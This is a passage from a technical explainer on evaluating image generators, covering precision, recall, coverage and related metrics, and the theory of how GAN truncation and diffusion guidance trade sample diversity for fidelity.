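| Share of the needed samples that the model makes | Expected coverage |
|---|---|
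| 100% | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.87 |
| 25% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.38 |

A model that makes half as many crowd scenes as it should loses only about a tenth of its coverage of crowds.

### A trade-off produced by geometry

Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023), in *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity*, found a flaw in precision and recall that can look like the trade-off. If the real data lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and the generated data on the surface of a sphere with the same centre and radius r, the two surfaces touch only when r = 1. Precision and recall should therefore both be near 0 once r is clearly different from 1, and in two dimensions they are.

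In many dimensions, random points on a sphere lie almost at right angles to one another as seen from the centre. Here the real points lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the generated points lie on a sphere of radius r with the same centre. By Pythagoras, two real points are about √2, or 1.41, apart, so the ball around each real point has about that radius. A generated point is about √(1 + r²) from a real one. For r = 0.5 this distance is 1.12, which is inside the balls, so precision is close to 1. For r = 1.1 it is 1.49, which is outside, so precision is close to 0. Recall is instead close to 0 for r = 0.5 and close to 1 for r = 1.1, because the balls around the generated points have a radius of about 1.41r. That is 0.71 when r = 0.5, too short to reach the real points, and 1.56 when r = 1.1, which is long enough.

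Generated data that lie too far inward get high precision and low recall, and data that lie too far outward get low precision and high recall. Neither set contains any realistic samples, but on a plot of precision against recall the two look like opposite ends of a Pareto front. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed proved this asymmetry in the limit of many dimensions, provided that the number of samples does not grow exponentially with the dimension.

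They also found the effect in photographs when they changed only the contrast of real training images and scored the results as if a model had made them. Washed-out images with 40% of the normal contrast got higher precision than unaltered ones. Over-exposed images with twice the normal contrast got higher recall than the washed-out ones, though changing the contrast adds no meaningful variety.

The proposed fix computes precision a second time with balls around the generated points, and counts a generated point as realistic if its ball contains a real point. This second value errs in the opposite direction, so the lower of the two, called symmetric precision, is near 0 on both sides. Symmetric recall is the lower of recall and coverage. Only these two measures passed the sphere check for both purpose and bounds.

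Symmetric precision has a new fault, though. It can be low for a model that makes only realistic samples but leaves out some kinds of data, and it failed both mode-dropping checks. If a model makes flawless samples of only one of ten equally common kinds, generated points of that kind outnumber real ones ten to one, so the tight balls around the generated points often contain no real point. By the coverage formula with the roles swapped, only about 38% of the balls contain one, so symmetric precision can be no higher than about 0.38.

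### Counting samples: ClippedCoverage and CADMA

Coverage reacts late because one generated point is enough to fill a ball. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, proposed ClippedCoverage, which counts the generated points in each real ball up to a maximum of k, divides by k, and averages over the balls. Even a perfect model scores below 1, because some balls contain fewer than k points by chance. With k = 5 and large samples, the raw score averages about 0.75 for a perfect model and about 0.47 for a model that produces useless samples half the time. Salvy and colleagues calculated the expected raw score for every share of useless samples and use it to convert the results, so that 0.75 becomes 1 and 0.47 becomes 0.5. A final score of 0.4 means that a set covers the data as well as a mixture of 40% good samples and 60%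 useless ones would, not that 60% of its images are bad.

When Salvy and colleagues reran the benchmark, ClippedCoverage passed 14 of the 30 tests, only one more than coverage, and the matching fidelity measure, Clipped Density, passed 19, only one more than density. They consider some of the failures unfair. In two cases ClippedCoverage scored 0.947 and 0.941 for identical distributions, where the test requires 0.95. Seven results for the older measures changed in the rerun because the benchmark's random seeds differ between runs, so I would not read much into a difference of one or two passes.

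*CADMA* (2026) goes further by pairing real and generated samples one to one. The method has four steps:

1. Draw a ball around each real point out to its kth nearest real neighbour, and shrink any ball that is larger than average to the average radius.
2. Link each real point to every generated point inside its ball.
3. Choose as many linked pairs as possible, using each point at most once. A standard algorithm finds the exact maximum.
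4. Divide the number of pairs by the number of real points, N. This is the capacity-aware coverage.

The points left without a partner give two further scores. The dropping score is the share of real points that have a generated point in their ball but no partner. Plain coverage, computed with the same balls, equals capacity-aware coverage plus the dropping score. The collapse score is the number of generated points that lie in some ball but have no partner, divided by N.

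The real points are again 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, as in the earlier example, with k = 1. One model generates 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. Another generates 1.0 and four points above 30.

| Generated points | Coverage | Capacity-aware coverage | Dropping | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 and four beyond 30 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

In the second model, the point 1.0 alone fills three balls, but it can be the partner of only one real point.

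The dropping score does not count real points whose balls are empty, although these points do lower the capacity-aware coverage. The score therefore rises as a mode fades, then falls again when the mode is gone. A low dropping score is a good sign only if coverage is high.

*CADMA* tested the method on seven Gaussian clusters and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One test moved samples from most modes into a single mode, and the other replaced samples with outliers. In both tests, the correct coverage falls in a straight line as more samples are moved or replaced, and the error is the average distance between the measured coverage and that line.

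| Diversity measure | Moved to one mode, Gaussian / CIFAR-10 | Replaced by outliers, Gaussian / CIFAR-10 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity-aware coverage | 0.019 / 0.039 | 0.023 / 0.025 | 0.027 |
| ClippedCoverage | 0.025 / 0.051 | 0.020 / 0.045 | 0.035 |
| Recall cover | 0.088 / 0.108 | 0.085 / 0.090 | 0.093 |
| Symmetric recall | 0.180 / 0.227 | 0.183 / 0.175 | 0.191 |
| Coverage | 0.204 / 0.239 | 0.203 / 0.189 | 0.209 |
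| Improved recall | 0.206 / 0.252 | 0.214 / 0.179 | 0.213 |

The top two rows are well ahead of plain coverage but close to each other, and ClippedCoverage did better on one of the four tests. CADMA also used k = 70, a value from the range that worked well on CIFAR-10 itself, while most of the other metrics used their recommended values of 3 to 5. I think there is a strong case for counting samples, but it is still unclear which way of counting is better. CADMA's advantage is the extra diagnosis, which takes about 1% more computing time.

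That diagnosis is useful for existing generators. These scores come from 25,000 real and 25,000 generated images for ImageNet's thousand classes:

| Generator | Precision | Capacity-aware coverage | Dropping | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM (diffusion) | 0.512 | 0.492 | 0.308 | 0.027 |
| DiT-XL-2 (diffusion) | 0.731 | 0.786 | 0.087 | 0.042 |
| DiT-XL-2, strong guidance | 0.926 | 0.826 | 0.035 | 0.145 |
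| BigGAN (GAN) | 0.531 | 0.461 | 0.180 | 0.113 |
| StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | 0.504 | 0.571 | 0.220 | 0.057 |

ADM and BigGAN have nearly the same precision and coverage but different faults. ADM makes too few samples in many of the regions it reaches, while BigGAN makes too many in some regions. On average, capacity-aware coverage was 0.708 for the diffusion models tested and 0.527 for the GANs.

The two rows for DiT-XL-2 are harder to interpret. Strong guidance raised coverage but also more than tripled the collapse score. When Stein and colleagues compared the same model with and without strong guidance, guidance lowered the Vendi score within each class but raised it for all classes together. *CADMA* used k = 20 for these generators, with only 25 real images per class, so each ball probably contains much of a class, and a loss of diversity within the class hardly lowers coverage. Small values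 of k also lower the score of a perfect model, so a score of 0.826 doesn't mean that a model is 83% of the way to perfect.

### The feature space and the reference set

Stein and colleagues compared measures of image generation with human judgement. They generated images with 41 of the best models available in 2023 and asked over 1,000 paid participants whether single images were real or generated. The findings about the measures still apply, though the models are now dated. With Inception features, no common score tracked human judgement well except on CIFAR-10. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets, while FID often gave better scores to GANs. On photographs of faces, the regions that most affected FID were typically outside the face. When DINOv2 replaced Inception, the Fréchet distance largely agreed with human judgement.

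Even with better features, high precision did not reliably go with images that fooled people. Using images released by Stein and colleagues, Salvy and colleagues found that ResFlow, a generator of small CIFAR-10 images, had the highest density of 13 models, at 2.47, although people had found its type of model the least realistic. Density is a measure related to precision, and outliers among the real photographs had raised ResFlow's score. About 150 of the 50,000 photographs were so far from the others that the ball around each one contained more than 1,000 generated images. The four most extreme balls, around photographs of a nearly uniform grey ship, a camouflaged cat, a horse with two visible legs and a toy ship on a stand, each contained more than 10,000. ResFlow scored 0.00 on Clipped Density, which limits every ball's radius to the median.

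Clipping does not solve the other case. Among nine face generators trained on FFHQ, a VAE called Efficient-VDVAE had the highest precision in *CADMA* and the highest Clipped Density in Salvy and colleagues, both with DINOv2 features. People found its faces less realistic than those of the GANs, diffusion models and transformers. VAE images tend to be smooth, so they may lie towards the inside of the real data like the washed-out photographs, but nobody has tested this.

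The choice of real images also affects which generated images score well on FID. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 15 to 50 denoising steps and compared its output with six reference sets of real images. More steps generally improved an automatic score of perceived image quality. FID also improved on two sets of faces, but got worse on three sets of varied scenes and objects. The table gives the share of the variation in FID that precision or recall alone accounts for.

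| Reference set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ (faces) | 0.989 | 0.672 |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 0.951 | 0.001 |
| MJHQ-30K (varied) | 0.734 | 0.025 |
| ImageNet (varied) | 0.690 | 0.949 |
| Flickr30K (varied) | 0.314 | 0.850 |
| COCO (varied) | 0.676 | 0.833 |

FID follows precision on the concentrated reference sets and recall on most of the dispersed ones. This pattern is provisional, because MJHQ-30K is an exception and each figure comes from only eight settings of one model. Switching to DINOv2 features or to a different distance did not remove the dependence on the reference set.

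### Copied images

A model that copies its training images can score higher than an ideal model on both fidelity and diversity. Suppose the training set has N images and is also the reference, and the model outputs N random draws from it, with replacement. Its precision is 1. With k = 5, each real ball contains at least five training images, and the chance that the model draws none of them is at most about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. Coverage is therefore above 0.99, while an ideal model that makes new images gets 0.97. Using other real photographs as the reference does not help much, because the training images are also samples from P.

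Alaa and colleagues designed the authenticity score to detect memorisation, but Stein and colleagues found that it doesn't work reliably. The results were almost the same when they computed it against the training images as against test images that the models had never seen. They suspect that the score mainly reflects fidelity, and a counting argument supports them. The score labels a generated image a likely copy if it is the nearest neighbour of a training image. A sample from a perfect model is as likely as any other training image to be a given training image's nearest neighbour, so on average it is the nearest neighbour of one, whereas a distorted image far from every training image is never labelled a likely copy.

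Stein and colleagues recommend searching for copies directly by measuring calibrated pixel distances between generated and training images, although this is laborious. They found that most of the CIFAR-10 models produced exact copies. For the larger datasets, they found no conclusive evidence of exact copies, and fewer than 0.5% of DiT-XL-2's images were close reconstructions of training images. They did not test whether models combine pieces of several training images.

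### Reading a published pair of scores

The same released faces from a latent diffusion model have a precision of 0.74 in Salvy and colleagues and 0.43 in *CADMA*. Both used DINOv2 features, but Salvy and colleagues used 50,000 images and k = 5, while *CADMA* used 70,000 images and, at least for recall, k = 3. Precision and recall are therefore comparable across papers only if the features, k, sample sizes and reference images all match. A precision of 0.74 also doesn't mean that 74% of the images look real.

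Rankings within one paper are much steadier. Precision in *CADMA* and Clipped Density in Salvy and colleagues rank the nine face generators in the same order, apart from one tie. If two similar models differ by 0.2 under identical settings, the difference is very probably real. A gap of 0.01 or 0.02 could be sampling noise, since Salvy and colleagues measured standard deviations just under 0.01 for their own two scores even with 50,000 images.

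Comparing one model at several settings is also fairly safe, as long as another measure confirms the change. If recall falls and coverage rises, the generated data may only have moved inwards, as on the spheres. If both fall, the model has probably lost variety, though the scores may greatly understate a gradual loss. Comparing families of models is riskier, because in the face example the VAE ranked first on every measure but people ranked it last. A claim that one family makes more realistic images than another also needs human judges.

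## How do sampling controls trade diversity for fidelity?

After training fixes a network's weights, its operator can still use settings called sampling controls to change how samples are drawn. The best-known ones steer samples towards whatever the model renders best or whatever most clearly fits the prompt. GANs had such a control first. Almost every text-to-image diffusion model now has another, classifier-free guidance, and researchers still disagree about exactly how it reduces variety.

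### Truncation in GANs

A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. During training, each number comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) used what they called the truncation trick. After training, they redrew any number whose magnitude exceeded a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold improved individual images but made the set less varied.

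*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which introduced StyleGAN, gives the usual reason why truncation helps. Rare kinds of image have few training examples, so the generator probably learns them badly. Truncation avoids them by keeping inputs near the middle of the bell curve.

Truncation can give the generator inputs that never occur in training. About 38% of draws from the bell curve lie within 0.5 of zero, so if z has 100 numbers, the chance that all of them do is about 2 × 10⁻⁴². Some of the larger models that Brock and colleagues trained produced saturated, distorted images from truncated inputs. Only 16% of their models tolerated truncation, but adding a small training penalty on similarity between the network's filters raised the share to 60%.

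StyleGAN has a gentler version. Its generator first converts z into a second list of numbers, w, and truncation moves w towards its average, w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Setting ψ = 1 changes nothing, ψ = 0 makes every image the same "average face", and values in between keep a fraction ψ of each face's deviation from that average. This worked reliably without any change to training.

Brock and colleagues plotted FID against the Inception Score (IS) at many thresholds. IS is computed by running the Inception classifier on the generated images, and it is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the predicted classes are evenly spread over the whole set. IS does not measure variety within a class, so a model that repeated one flawless image per class could come close to the maximum of 1,000 on ImageNet. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, list two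 settings of BigGAN-deep, a deeper variant of the model. One has an FID of 5.7 and an IS of 124.5. The other, truncated for the highest IS, has an FID of 25 and an IS of 253.

### Classifier guidance

Obvious imitations of truncation fail in diffusion models. Reducing the random noise added during sampling, or scaling up the network's predictions, gives blurry images. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, found a method that works, which uses an image classifier:

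1. Train a classifier to recognise the class c of an image at every level of added noise.
2. At each denoising step, compute the change to the current noisy image that would raise the classifier's log-probability for c fastest.
3. Multiply this change by a scale s and add it to the direction in which the diffusion model would move the image anyway.
4. Take the step and repeat.

In symbols, the image moves along

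∇log p_t(x|c) + s ∇log p_t(c|x)

where p_t is the probability density of images with noise level t, and ∇log p_t points in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest. The diffusion network supplies the first term, because predicting the noise in an image amounts to estimating this direction. The classifier supplies the second.

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports precision and recall on ImageNet at several scales. It compares an ordinary classifier with a robust one, which was trained to withstand tiny changes designed to fool it.

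| Scale s | Precision / recall, ordinary classifier | Precision / recall, robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.74 / 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 / 0.53 | 0.82 / 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84 / 0.46 | 0.86 / 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 / 0.37 | 0.89 / 0.39 |

Each column shows how one trained diffusion model trades recall for precision as the guidance scale increases. With the ordinary classifier, the first increase in scale lowers recall by one point for each point of precision gained, and the last lowers it by 4.5. The robust classifier does at least as well on both measures at every scale, so a better classifier improves the trade-off, though only a little. FID was best at s = 0.5 with the ordinary classifier and at s = 1 with the robust one.

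### Classifier-free guidance

Ho and Salimans objected that classifier guidance needs an extra classifier, which must learn from noisy images, so existing classifiers won't do. They also objected that it resembles an adversarial attack, in which small changes to an image fool a classifier without making the image better. FID and IS depend on a classifier too, so some of the apparent gains might have come from fooling that classifier.

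Their alternative needs only the diffusion model. In training, they replaced the class label with an empty one in a random 10% or 20% of cases. (Replacing half the labels gave worse results.) The same network then learns to predict the noise in images of class c, ε_c, and the noise in images in general, ε_u. Sampling goes as follows:

1. Start from pure noise.
2. Run the network twice on the current image, once with the condition and once without, to get ε_c and ε_u.
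3. Combine the two predictions: ε = γε_c + (1 − γ)ε_u.
4. Use ε to take an ordinary denoising step, and go back to step 2 until no noise is left.

The formula in step 3 is the same as ε_u + γ(ε_c − ε_u). With γ = 0, the condition has no effect, and γ = 1 gives ordinary conditional sampling. Values above 1 exaggerate the condition's effect. If the network predicts 0.5 for a pixel without the condition and 0.6 with it, γ = 3 gives 0.8.

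Ho and Salimans write the formula as (1 + w)ε_c − wε_u, so γ = 1 + w. Applying classifier guidance with scale s to an already conditional model would also match γ = 1 + s if the networks and the classifier were exact. Papers use all these conventions, so a "guidance scale of 3" can mean γ = 3 or γ = 4.

Their results on ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, with 256 denoising steps and with w converted to γ, were:

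| γ | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1.5 | 2.98 | 208 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 3 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

FID was best at a guidance scale of γ = 1.3, and by γ = 2 it was worse than with no guidance, while IS kept rising. At 64 × 64 pixels, FID was best at γ = 1.1. Guidance also beat truncation here, since at γ = 5 the diffusion model had both a lower FID and a higher IS than the heavily truncated BigGAN-deep. Text-to-image models lose variety in the same way. In *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), the recall and Vendi score of Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell as the guidance weight rose from 3.5 to 7.5.

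If the network had learned the data distribution exactly, ordinary conditional sampling would reproduce it, and any guidance would make FID worse. Since weak guidance lowers FID, the unguided model must make errors that this guidance partly repairs. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, distinguish two ways in which guidance could improve images. Guidance may distort the distribution in a direction people like, such as towards uncluttered pictures of a single object, or it may keep samples in regions where the network is accurate.

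They demonstrated the latter with one-dimensional data that had one dominant cluster and many small ones. A small network learned accurate denoising directions near the dominant cluster and poor ones elsewhere. Without guidance, its samples differed from those of an exact denoiser. At γ = 3, both sets of samples gathered around the dominant cluster, and the difference shrank. As in the earlier example of easy and hard images, guidance makes the model produce fewer of the samples it generates badly.

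### The usual account, and why it is wrong

The combination in step 3 of the guided sampler points in the direction in which the log of

p_t(x|c)^γ p_t(x)^(1−γ)

rises fastest. This makes it tempting to conclude that guidance draws samples from the density proportional to p(x|c)^γ p(x)^(1−γ), known as the tilted density. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) still describes guidance as approximately doing this.

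By Bayes' rule, the tilted density is also proportional to p(x) p(c|x)^γ, which shows why it would lose variety. Suppose close-up portraits and street scenes are equally common among all pictures, and the caption "a dog" has probability 0.9 for a portrait and 0.3 for a street scene. Ordinary conditional sampling then gives 75% portraits. At γ = 3 the weights become 0.9³ = 0.729 and 0.3³ = 0.027, so 96% of the samples are portraits. Lowering the temperature of a language model has a similar effect on the probabilities of words.

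A diffusion sampler is guaranteed to work when the directions it follows at successive noise levels all belong to one distribution with more or less noise added. Guidance does not meet this condition because it adds noise to p(x|c) and p(x) separately and then tilts the results. Tilting first and then adding noise would give a different distribution, so the guided directions do not belong to any one noised distribution.

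Bradley and Nakkiran worked out a case by hand. Images that fit the condition follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and all images follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. The tilted density is proportional to

exp(−γx²/2) × exp(−(1 − γ)x²/4) = exp(−(γ + 1)x²/4)

which is a Gaussian with variance 2/(γ + 1). At γ = 3, the variance is 0.5.

Now run the guided sampler. Adding noise of variance t turns the two variances into 1 + t and 2 + t. The deterministic sampler, which uses randomness only for its starting point, then follows the equation

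dx/dt = (x/2) × [γ/(1 + t) + (1 − γ)/(2 + t)]

from a large value of t down to 0. Its solution is proportional to (1 + t)^(γ/2) (2 + t)^((1−γ)/2). When t is large this is close to √t, the standard deviation of the starting noise. At t = 0 it equals 2^((1−γ)/2). The samples therefore end up with variance 2^(1−γ), which at γ = 3 is 0.25, half of what the usual account predicts.

The stochastic sampler adds fresh noise at every step. Without guidance, it gives the same distribution as the deterministic sampler, but with guidance, the variance of its samples is (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ − 1).

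| γ | Tilted density | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.008 |

(The paper's text puts the stochastic variance at about twice the tilted one when γ is large. Its formulas give about half.)

In this example, the usual account still holds if the scale is relabelled, because the deterministic sampler at γ matches the tilted density at 2^γ − 1. The variance of 0.25, for instance, is that of the tilted density at γ = 7. Another example from the same paper shows that relabelling does not work in general. Two classes form Gaussian clusters far apart, so the tilted density for one class is almost the same as its ordinary distribution. Both guided samplers still moved the cluster's mean, and the deterministic one also made the cluster lopsided.

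Guided sampling is still related to the tilted density. Bradley and Nakkiran proved that, as the steps become very small, the stochastic guided sampler is equivalent to alternating between an ordinary deterministic denoising step for the conditional distribution and a step of Langevin dynamics, which is a small move towards higher density plus random noise. The Langevin step targets the tilted density at the current noise level, with 2γ − 1 in place of γ. Many Langevin steps at each noise level would bring the samples close to that density, but guidance takes only one before the noise level changes.

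### The tilted density as a limit

In *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026) compare guidance with sampling from the tilted density. They define a sampler's alignment gain as the average increase in log p(c|x), with p(c|x) implied by the model's own conditional and unconditional predictions. Its perception cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its samples from the model's ordinary conditional distribution. They prove that no sampler achieves a higher alignment gain than the tilted density at the same perception cost.

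The lowest attainable divergence rises faster as the gain increases. Along this frontier, a small increase in gain adds γ − 1 times as much divergence. This rate is 0 at γ = 1, 2 at γ = 3 and 5 at γ = 6.

Guidance increases the divergence from the unconditional distribution by exactly the alignment gain plus the perception cost. Metzer and colleagues measure diversity by taking e^(−sum) as the fraction of coverage that guidance keeps. In the Gaussian example at γ = 3, the tilted density has an alignment gain of 0.125 and a perception cost of 0.097, so it keeps e^(−0.222), or 80%, of its coverage. The deterministic sampler has a gain of 0.188 and a cost of 0.318, so it keeps 60%.

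In that example, the guided samples still lie on the frontier, but further along it than intended. Real models fall short of the frontier. For the zebra class in DiT-XL/2, the guided sampler had a higher divergence than its gain required at every scale tested. These measurements used the stochastic sampler, but most image generators use deterministic ones.

A single default guidance scale γ also reduces variety much more for some prompts than for others. Metzer and colleagues generated images with the 4-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2, a recent text-to-image model. At γ = 1, the images for each prompt varied widely in layout, light, pose and style. At γ = 6.25, a recommended setting for this model, corgis in space all had the same pose on a bicycle in front of a galaxy. Pictures of houses still showed different buildings and framing at γ = 13.

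Despite its name, the perception cost measures distance from what the model would produce without guidance, which may itself differ from real photographs. By this measure, even the weak guidance that cut FID from 7.27 to 2.43 only reduces naturalness.

### Samples at the edge of a class

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance*, proved for Gaussian mixtures that, under mild conditions, guidance never lowers the probability that a sample belongs to the intended class. They also proved that it never increases the entropy of the output. These results don't establish where the samples end up, which Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) worked out for two classes on a line in *What does guidance do?*

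Suppose one class lies between 1 and 2 and the other between −2 and −1. For the right-hand class c, p(c|x) is 1 everywhere between 1 and 2, so the tilted density is the same for every γ. Guided samples still pile up near 2, the edge farthest from the other class, although guidance would have no effect here if the usual account were correct.

Noise explains this too, because the two classes blur into each other at middle noise levels. A noisy point at 0.5 could have come from either class, while one at 3 almost certainly came from the right-hand class, so guidance pushes points to the right. As the noise fades, the classes separate and the push disappears, but by then the points have gone past 2. The remaining denoising steps bring them back only to the nearest part of the class, its edge.

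Chidambaram and colleagues proved that, as the guidance strength γ grows, almost all samples fall within a narrowing strip at the far edge of the class, though the strip shrinks very slowly, in proportion to 1/√(ln(γ − 1)). Two overlapping Gaussian classes have no edge, and strong guidance pushes nearly all samples beyond √(γ − 1), into a tail where real examples are rare.

They also explain why very strong guidance damages fidelity. On their way past the edge, samples cross a region that training data rarely reach, so the network's predictions there can be wrong. For any non-zero level of average prediction error, they construct a case in which strong enough guidance leaves almost every sample outside the support of the data. The samples then lose fidelity as well as diversity.

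Their experiments support the theory on simple data. With uniform squares and handwritten digits, samples overshot and returned at high γ, and the best results came at γ = 4, the largest value they tried without a marked overshoot. On ImageNet, samples did not overshoot even at a scale of 25. However, its classes are not cleanly separated, and with only 50 images per setting, the measured direction between them was noisy. As the scale rose, more pixel values fell outside the valid range. The best-looking images came at a scale of 5, the largest without this problem.

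### Three stages of denoising

An example with two separated classes shows how samples move within one cluster, but a prompt such as "a dog" covers many clusters, and users mostly notice when whole kinds of picture disappear. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-Wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, modelled the images that fit a prompt as a mixture of Gaussian clusters, and images in general as one wider Gaussian centred on 0. In this model, guided sampling goes through three stages.

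In the direction-shift stage, noise hides the separate clusters, and the network can detect only their weighted average, μ̄. Ordinary sampling moves toward this average, and guided sampling moves toward γμ̄, which is farther out. Suppose 70% of dog pictures lie around 2 (outdoors) and 30% around −2 (indoors), so that μ̄ = 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. With γ = 5, guided sampling moves toward 4, beyond the centre of the outdoor cluster.

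In the mode-separation stage, the clusters become distinct and each sample moves towards one of them. Guidance speeds this up but does not eliminate the region from which samples reach the weaker cluster. Jin and colleagues proved that, for two clusters, this region exists and does not depend on γ. The weaker cluster loses samples because the earlier pull has already carried most of them elsewhere.

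In the concentration stage, the noise is nearly gone and each sample moves towards the centre of its cluster. Guidance strengthens this pull, so samples within a cluster become more alike. For example, samples of dogs outdoors still show dogs outdoors, but the fur, pose and background vary less between samples.

The theory predicts that strong early guidance reduces the variety of kinds of picture, while strong late guidance reduces the variety of detail. Jin and colleagues tested this on large diffusion models by applying strong guidance only early, only late or throughout. Early guidance reduced overall diversity, as predicted. To test the late stage, they started runs from the same noise and disturbed them slightly halfway through. With very strong late guidance, the runs still ended up with nearly identical details. They also used the theory to design a schedule that varies γ during sampling.

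### Magnification and the zero-noise sample

The three-stage analysis describes tendencies but does not give the distribution that guidance produces. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives that distribution exactly for a special case. The images that fit the condition again form several Gaussian clusters, all equally far from a common centre, and images in general form one Gaussian around that centre. The important extra assumption is that every cluster has the same covariance as the Gaussian for images in general.

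With equal covariances, the guided sampler moves points exactly as an unguided sampler would for a magnified mixture, in which each cluster is γ times as far from the centre and has γ times the variance. But producing that mixture would require starting from noise with variance γ. The guided sampler starts from noise with variance 1, so its starting points lie too close to zero. The output therefore contains too many images generated from weak noise and is biased towards the zero-noise sample, the image generated from no noise at all.

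The correction is a weight that multiplies the density of the magnified mixture:

W = γ^(n/2) exp(−((γ − 1)/(2γ)) ‖z‖²)

Here n is the number of dimensions and z is the starting noise that would produce a given sample, measured in units of the clusters' spread. The fraction (γ − 1)/(2γ) never exceeds 1/2, however large γ becomes, which limits the pull towards the zero-noise sample. Pfrommer and colleagues proved that W never falls off faster with distance from that sample than a Gaussian as wide as one of the original clusters.

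Their one-dimensional example has two equally common clusters at −3 and 3, each with standard deviation 1, and a single Gaussian at 0 for images in general. Their formula gives these values for the right-hand cluster:

| γ | Centre after magnification | Median of the guided samples | Width of the middle half, magnified only | Width of the middle half, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
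| 3 | 9 | 8.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 30 | 27.0 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 60 | 54.7 | 6.0 | 3.4 |

The zero-noise sample is at 0, midway between the clusters, and each cluster leans towards it. Both clusters remain at every γ. The samples spread out as γ grows, but less than magnification alone would cause. The example is a simplified and exaggerated version of an image model. At γ = 3 its typical sample is already five standard deviations from the centre of the real cluster, whereas image models produce good pictures at that setting.

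Pfrommer and colleagues looked for the same effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 Klein and ImageNet models they trained themselves. They generated 10,000 images per prompt or class at each guidance scale, from the same starting noise. Stronger guidance pushed each cluster of images in the direction the theory predicts and had no net effect along random directions. The distribution within clusters also became skewed towards the centre, as predicted.

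The most direct test used prompts whose images split about evenly between two options, such as an animal facing left or right. The theory predicts that guidance favours whichever option the zero-noise sample shows. The test used FLUX.2 Klein with 512 starting points per prompt. As γ rose from 1 to 12, the share of the favoured option grew, though some images still showed the other option. The main plot shows the five prompts with the largest increases, so a typical prompt shifts less. Because true zero noise gives broken images in this model, the test used random noise with its coarse patterns removed, which approximates the zero-noise point in the theory.

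They also started the sampler from noise with variance γ, as the magnified mixture requires. The resulting images had obvious defects, but their layouts and styles varied more than those produced from the usual starting noise. This supports the idea that starting noise with too little variance causes part of the uniformity.

### Where the accounts agree and differ

In all these analyses, guidance exaggerates what distinguishes images that fit the condition from images in general, and it does not sample the tilted density. The analyses differ in what they assume about the two distributions.

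| Analysis | Images that fit the condition | Images in general | Effect of strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley and Nakkiran, Gaussian example | one Gaussian | a wider Gaussian | the spread shrinks exponentially |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | one of two clusters | both clusters | samples collect far from the other cluster |
| Jin and colleagues | several narrow clusters | one wider Gaussian | weak clusters lose samples, and every cluster tightens |
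| Pfrommer and colleagues | several clusters | a Gaussian as wide as each cluster | clusters move outwards and lean towards the zero-noise sample |

The last two analyses give consistent accounts of how whole clusters are lost. When the clusters are unequal, a sampler started from zero noise first moves towards their weighted average, μ̄, and so tends to end up in the dominant cluster. The biases towards μ̄ and towards the zero-noise sample then favour the same pictures. When two equal clusters lie on opposite sides of the centre, μ̄ is 0 and neither analysis predicts that one cluster will be favoured.

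Jin and colleagues find that guidance reduces variety within a cluster, but in the one-dimensional example of Pfrommer and colleagues, guidance increases it. The difference probably comes from the width of the clusters. Repeating the Gaussian calculation with variance v for the condition and u for images in general gives guided samples a variance of v(v/u)^(γ−1). If v and u are equal, guidance does not change the variance. If v is just 10% smaller than u, guidance at γ = 5 removes about a third of it. Pfrommer and colleagues concede that equal covariances are unrealistic, since images in general should vary more than images of one kind. For real prompts, guidance is therefore more likely to reduce variety of detail.

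Most of the theory also assumes that the network's predictions are exact. This is enough to explain why guidance reduces diversity, but it leaves out the errors that make guidance useful. Pfrommer and colleagues modeled images in general as a single Gaussian because unconditional models produce much worse images than conditional ones, and they suspect that guidance helps because of this mismatch. If so, better unconditional models could make guidance less beneficial.

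## Have newer image models improved on both?

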